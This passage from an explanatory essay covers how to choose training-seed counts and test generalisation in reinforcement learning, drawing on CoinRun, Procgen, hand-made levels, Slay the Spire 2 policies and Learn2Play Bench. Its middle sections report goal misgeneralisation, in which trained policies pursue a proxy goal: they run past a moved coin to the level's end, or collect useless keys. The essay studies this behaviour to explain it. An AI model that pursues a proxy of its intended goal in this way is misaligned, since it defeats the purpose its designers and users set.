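*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on a million distinct mazes and tested it on 256 others. One training schedule drew 2.3 million mazes, an average of just over two visits to each. Another drew 640,000, so it couldn't have included every maze. With 256 test mazes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of about six points either way, which is too wide to detect a small gap.

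These set-ups leave much less opportunity to memorise individual games than 26,000 visits to each CoinRun level. But they don't vary the number of games, so we can't tell from them how few would have been enough.

In *RLVE* (2025), an "environment" is a whole type of generated problem, not a single seed. Training on more types improved language models' results on types they had never trained on. New seeds for one type don't provide the same variety, so this result doesn't show how many seeds are needed to close the gap.

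#### Do the older counts still hold?

Larger models may well need fewer levels for the same game, so the older counts are useful starting points for them rather than requirements. In CoinRun, changing the network alone cut the number of levels needed to get within 2 points from 16,000 to about 4,000. In Procgen, making the network two or four times as wide improved the scores of policies trained on 500 levels, while the small three-layer network almost completely failed to learn.

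In 2026, the Mario collector was still improving as the number of training levels rose beyond 10,000, and larger networks can also memorise larger sets. Of the recent studies, only the Mario one varied the number of levels, and it used the same network throughout. An experimenter with a new game or a much larger model therefore has to measure again how many levels are needed.

### Choosing the number of training seeds

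To choose the number of training seeds, an experimenter can train policies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seeds and compare their scores. The smaller sets are the first 100 and the first 1,000 seeds from a single list of 10,000, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. Repeating the experiment with a new list each time shows how much the result depends on the particular seeds.

The network, its settings and, at least at first, the total number of training steps should stay the same across the three sizes. Each size needs several training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two sizes' mean scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points with five runs per size.

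The experimenter then plays every policy on its own training seeds and on a common set of validation seeds, and runs a random player on both sets as a baseline. Each policy must choose actions the same way on both sets, because a change of method can badly distort the measured gap. In Miner, a Procgen digging game, Keshari found that the same policies averaged 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. Random play scored 1.17.

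Both averages go on one plot, with the number of seeds on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width.

| Training score | Validation score | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Much lower but rising | Too few seeds | Add seeds |
| High | Equally high and flat | None | Stop |
| Low | Equally low | Too little training or too small a network | Train longer or enlarge the network |
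| Falls as seeds increase | Also falls | Too few visits to each game | Train longer on the larger set |

A workable rule, fixed in advance, is to stop adding training seeds when a tenfold increase raises the validation score by less than 2 points and the margin of error rules out a much larger gain. If the score is still climbing at 10,000 seeds, the next size to try is 100,000.

As an example of the rule, the deeper CoinRun network solved 66.6% of unseen levels after training on 100 levels and 84.8% after training on 1,000. It solved 97.3% after training on 8,000 and 97.5% after 12,000, so training on 10,000 would give about 97%. That is 12 points better than 1,000, so under the rule the next size to try is 100,000. But training on fresh levels in every episode gave only 98.3%, so 100,000 levels would probably add about one point, and 10,000 would be enough. In RandomMazes, the same procedure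 would lead to about 100,000 mazes or more.

If the curve flattens while a gap remains, adding seeds at the same training length may help little, and a different network or more regularisation is worth trying. If the score drops at the largest training set, as the Mario killer's did, a longer run is needed before anyone concludes that the extra seeds did harm.

Choosing the number of training environments is also a form of selection, so the test seeds stay unused until that choice is final. Chen and colleagues recorded test scores every 10 to 25 rounds during training and acknowledge that this allowed them to adapt their methods to the test. They reported the final checkpoint rather than the one with the best test score, which only partly solves the problem.

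### Using a fresh seed for every episode

When a simulator can generate unlimited games with no extra work, there is often no reason to limit the number of training seeds, and the program can draw a new one for every episode. A limited set still makes sense when games take a lot of work to create, when a benchmark requires it, or when the aim is to measure how well a method learns from few examples.

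When every training game uses a fresh seed, the policy is scored on games it hasn't learned from yet. Its training score is therefore already close to an out-of-sample score, and the usual gap between training and test scores is no longer meaningful. In CoinRun, the deeper network scored 98.1% in training and 98.3% in testing under this condition. Training scores are also close to out-of-sample for a language model that attempts the same new board eight times before its next update, because it makes all eight attempts before learning from any of them.

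A running average of training scores is a poor substitute for a final test because it mixes results from several versions of the policy and may include games with extra random actions for exploration. The speed of improvement can also mislead. Cobbe and colleagues warn that well-chosen settings can speed up learning on unlimited levels without improving generalisation from a limited set, and they recommend using a fixed training set to compare how well methods generalise.

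The final test needs its own fixed list of seeds, and the training program should reject any seed on it. In a game with few distinct positions, new seeds may mostly repeat games from training, so the experimenter has to reserve positions rather than seeds for testing.

Some training programs replace their games at intervals. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a study of robot navigation, generated new training maps every million steps and tested on 1,000 separate maps from each of several map generators. Between replacements, a policy can start to fit the current maps, so its training score may rise and then drop when new maps arrive. The policy's first attempts at each new map, before any update based on that map, give the fairest estimate of how it handles unseen maps.

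## What a small gap leaves untested

Unseen seeds from the same generator test a policy on new draws from the same distribution. In the four-card guessing game, a policy could play all 24 possible decks optimally and still fail with a fifth card. No choice of test seeds would reveal this. Test seeds also can't reveal whether the policy depends on anything else the generator never varies, including flaws that all its seeds share, such as linked random number streams.

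### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues placed the coin at the far right of every level, and touching it is the only source of reward. A policy that has learned to reach the coin therefore scores the same on every seed as one that has learned to go right. The near-perfect scores that CoinRun policies reach on unseen levels don't show which of the two they learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The policy still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something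 other than what the training rewarded.

A policy that goes right and one that goes to the end wall also behave the same way on ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The policy reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates.

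A score on the moved coins is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their policy got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that just moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5%, because a player heading right often runs into the coin by accident. With so many levels, the 3.6-point difference is more than ten standard errors, so it isn't luck. But the trained policy may have done better only because it avoids monsters and lava. On one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

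Langosco and colleagues compared their trained policy with a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The trained policy missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly affected its play.

A low score on moved coins could also mean that the policy can't play the new levels at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a check that uses three scores: the score on levels where the true goal and the suspected substitute goal coincide, and the score for each goal on levels where they differ. If only the score for the true goal is low, the policy can play but pursues the wrong goal. If all three are low, it can't play.

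#### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere at test time. Mazes needed more variation. When the training mazes always had the cheese in the top right corner, the policy went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

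A little variation helps a test much less than it helps training. Suppose a generator moves the coin in 2% of levels, and a policy that runs to the right gets every coin at the end of a level but only 59% of the moved ones. It averages 99.2% on unseen seeds, and hardly anyone would investigate the missing 0.8 points. The policy's weakness on moved coins is clear only if the experimenter reports those levels separately.

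Sometimes the training levels don't determine which behaviour is correct. In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test contained a red line and a yellow gem. The policy went for the gem 89% of the time. That counts as a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

### Generated levels and hand-made ones

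Human designers build levels that a generator may never produce. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four arcade games and gave each policy a new level in every episode. They tested the policies on 30 generated levels at each of two difficulties and on each game's five human-designed levels.

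The table shows, for each game, the average score of the best training method as a share of the maximum possible. The generated levels are those at the highest difficulty.

| Game | Generated levels | Five hand-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11% to 47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10% to 20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% on all five |

The skill carried over in Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges fireballs, though the figures come from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, four trained policies made a combined 120 attempts at each hand-made level and never won.

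To look for the cause, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game and mapped them with the hand-made levels by similarity. One hand-made Frogs level has a river on the starting row, which their generator never produces. The other four lay close to a small cluster of generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues say it isn't clear why the policies failed on those too. In Boulderdash, all five hand-made levels lay far from the generated ones, probably because the amount of open space is fixed in the hand-made levels but varies in the generated ones. Making such a map requires no training, and an experimenter can use it before the test to spot differences between the two sets of levels.

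Hand-made levels can also differ in which game features they contain. In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) trained policies on at most two of a game's five levels and tested them on all five. They found that the choice of training levels affected how well the policies did on the rest. The first two levels generally lacked some of the game's features, and policies trained on them generalised poorly. In Missile Command, for example, the first two levels contain only red missiles, while later ones add faster blue missiles.

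### What a seed cannot control

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when a seed determines everything about a level, the experimenter can control little beyond the number of training seeds. Testing one feature, such as the number of enemies, takes considerable extra work because someone has to label the generated levels or rework the generator to control that feature separately.

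The average over seeds can hide a specific weakness. Suppose one level in ten has a moving platform. One policy wins 90% of levels, with or without platforms. Another wins 99% of levels without a platform and 9% of those with one. Both average 90% on unseen seeds, so if they do equally well in training, their generalisation gaps are the same.

An experimenter who controls the settings directly can ask more precise questions. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Testing with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, while testing with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range. A policy may pass the first test and fail the second, and an experimenter couldn't tell from a random seed which kind of test it had produced. Kirk and colleagues recommend generators that fill in the details at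 random but let the researcher control the main features.

#### When new seeds are the right test

If the policy will be used on games from the same generator, a test on unseen seeds measures the performance its users will get. For example, Chen and colleagues ran the networks of AlphaDefect, the Slay the Spire 2 system, in the released game on a public livestream, so nobody needed to know how the networks would do on a different game. They expected 642.5 wins in 866 runs, based on the win rates on test seeds, and the networks won 645. Luck alone would typically move that total by about 13 in either direction.

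Kirk and colleagues consider training on the full range of seeds and testing on held-out ones a weak test of generalisation. They still think it should be the standard for all reinforcement learning, because testing on the training environment is an even weaker test.

Harder tests are also difficult to interpret until a policy has passed the test on unseen seeds. Justesen and colleagues trained a Zelda policy on a single hand-made level, where it scored 6.97 out of 8. On the other four hand-made levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, mostly worse than random play. The policy had memorised its training level and also did badly on generated levels, so the low scores can't be attributed to the other four levels being hand-made.

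### SpireZero across game versions

Developers change the rules of a game after release, and a score on unseen seeds applies only to the version tested. Wang and colleagues tested SpireZero, their Slay the Spire 2 policy, on several versions of the game. It won 73% of unseen games on average with the five original characters. Without retraining, the same networks won 60% on the older version 0.107.1, where the best language model won 35%.

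The 13-point drop doesn't measure overfitting alone, because version 0.107.1 also has different cards and monsters and may be harder to win. That version already had the repaired random number generator, so linked streams can't explain the drop. Training a network on the older version would show how much of the drop comes from the differences between versions.

The update to version 0.114 rebalanced the cards of one character, the Fool. SpireZero's win rate with the Fool fell from 55% to 21%, while its win rates with the other five characters changed by less than one point on average. Wang and colleagues had recorded a prediction of this pattern from the list of changes before playing a game on the new version. They then reversed the changes in the game's code and found that the changes accounted for the whole loss. It came from 40 cards, none of which lowered the win rate by more than a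 few points. After training on 300 million more decisions, SpireZero had regained only 10 of the 34 points it lost with the Fool.

An earlier update, version 0.113, changed 57 cards, 69 relics and 35 monsters, but nearly all of the Ironclad's 10-point loss came from one card, Forgotten Ritual. Before the update, the card gave energy whenever the player used it. Now it does so only if another card has left the fight that turn. Restoring the old rule for this card alone brought back all 10 points. Training on the new rules also recovered the loss within three to five hours.

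No one could have predicted these losses from the policy's score on unseen seeds before either update, because the losses depended on which cards the policy relied on. An experimenter can find that out by counting how often the policy takes each card.

Testing on unseen seeds also reveals little about options that a policy avoids. After the update, the Ironclad policy learned to stop taking Forgotten Ritual. When Wang and colleagues restored the card's old rule, the policy declined the card all 156 times, although it had once taken it three times out of four. The policy also almost never takes cards that work only in combination, whereas strong human players take the most famous of these between 33% and 50% of the time. It declines such cards on new seeds too, so the score doesn't show what it is missing.

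### Games a language model already knows

A language model has usually been trained on text about a well-known game before an experimenter trains it further or tests it. In blackjack, a new seed produces a new shoe, but many books and web pages list the recommended action for every hand. A good score on new shoes rules out memorization of those shoes, but the model could still have learned to play from the earlier text rather than from the experimenter's training games. Comparing its scores on the same seeds before and after the experimenter's training shows how much that training added.

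Anecdotal evidence suggests that this background knowledge matters. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang reports that Anthropic's model Claude played noticeably better with the Ironclad, a character from the first game that people have discussed online for years, than with the Necrobinder. But the Ironclad is also simpler to play, and the comparison covers only a few runs. The research group Epoch AI looks for somewhat obscure games when it tests how well AI systems learn, so that the systems don't already know them from training.

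*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 20 newly written text games whose rules are hidden and often counterintuitive. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The models play each game several times and can use what happened in earlier episodes, but their weights stay fixed.

Ten of the games are "re-shuffled" between episodes, which changes what the player sees, such as the menu, the guests or the layout, but keeps the underlying rule. Much like new seeds, re-shuffling therefore tests a model on new instances but not on new rules. Li and colleagues compared it with a control that repeated the same instance in every episode. The table shows each model's average gain per episode over ten episodes, in points out of 100.

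| Model | Same instance | Re-shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest of the seven models when the instance repeated but came sixth when it changed, while Qwen went from last to first. Testing only on repeated instances would have ranked these two almost backwards. The exact order is uncertain, because each figure rests on three trials per game and Qwen's covers nine games instead of ten. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.6-SOL lost nothing from re-shuffling when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, instead of the tool used for the table.

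In the game Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes. In one recorded run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the first five episodes, although the king had rejected some of the dishes in that position. Opus 5 worked out which properties the accepted dishes shared and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

### Further tests, from near to far

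An experimenter who wants to claim more than that the policy plays new games from the same generator can test it in stages, each less like training than the last.

| Test | What changes | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Only the random draw | The policy fits its particular training games |
| Shifted generator settings | Positions, proportions or difficulty | It relies on something the old settings kept fixed or within a range |
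| Hand-made levels | The structure of the levels | The generator leaves out features that designers use |
| New opponents | How the other players behave | It has learned to play against particular opponents |
| Changed rules | What moves, cards or objects do | It relies on an old rule |
| New games | Almost everything | Its skill belongs to one game |

Each reading assumes that the policy passed the tests above it and that the new test isn't simply harder. Researchers can check the second assumption with random play, a scripted player or a policy trained under the new conditions. Blüml and colleagues checked it for their altered Atari games with 128 volunteers, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and one variation for 15 minutes each. If people did at least as well on the variation as on the original, difficulty couldn't explain a policy's drop in performance.

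The order reflects distance from training, not how much a policy's score will drop. A policy can fail even on easier levels. Justesen and colleagues trained policies for 60 million steps on Zelda levels of difficulty 1. The policies scored 3.56 on new levels of that difficulty but 0.27 at difficulty 0.5, which is below random play. After 40 million more steps, the score on the easier levels rose to 3.05, so the failure was partly due to too little training.

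Changing the level settings can also change which goal a policy appears to have. In a maze game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns points, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policy took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a good strategy in training because keys were scarce.

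Pong shows why opponents need their own test. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which trained policies used the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own, and did worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. In one variation, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the policy's side, which makes the ball no harder to return. New seeds alone would not have exposed this dependence, because the opponent would have followed the ball in every game.

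It is best to change one thing at a time. If a policy fails on a hand-made level with a new opponent and a new rule, the level, the opponent or the rule could have caused the failure. When a real update changes many rules together, testers can still find the cause by reversing the changes one by one, as Wang and colleagues did.

The last step makes sense only for some systems. A network built for CoinRun has no way to name a card, so testing it on the guessing game would be uninformative. A language model can attempt any game described in words, and using a game with unfamiliar rules helps distinguish learning from reliance on what the model had already read.
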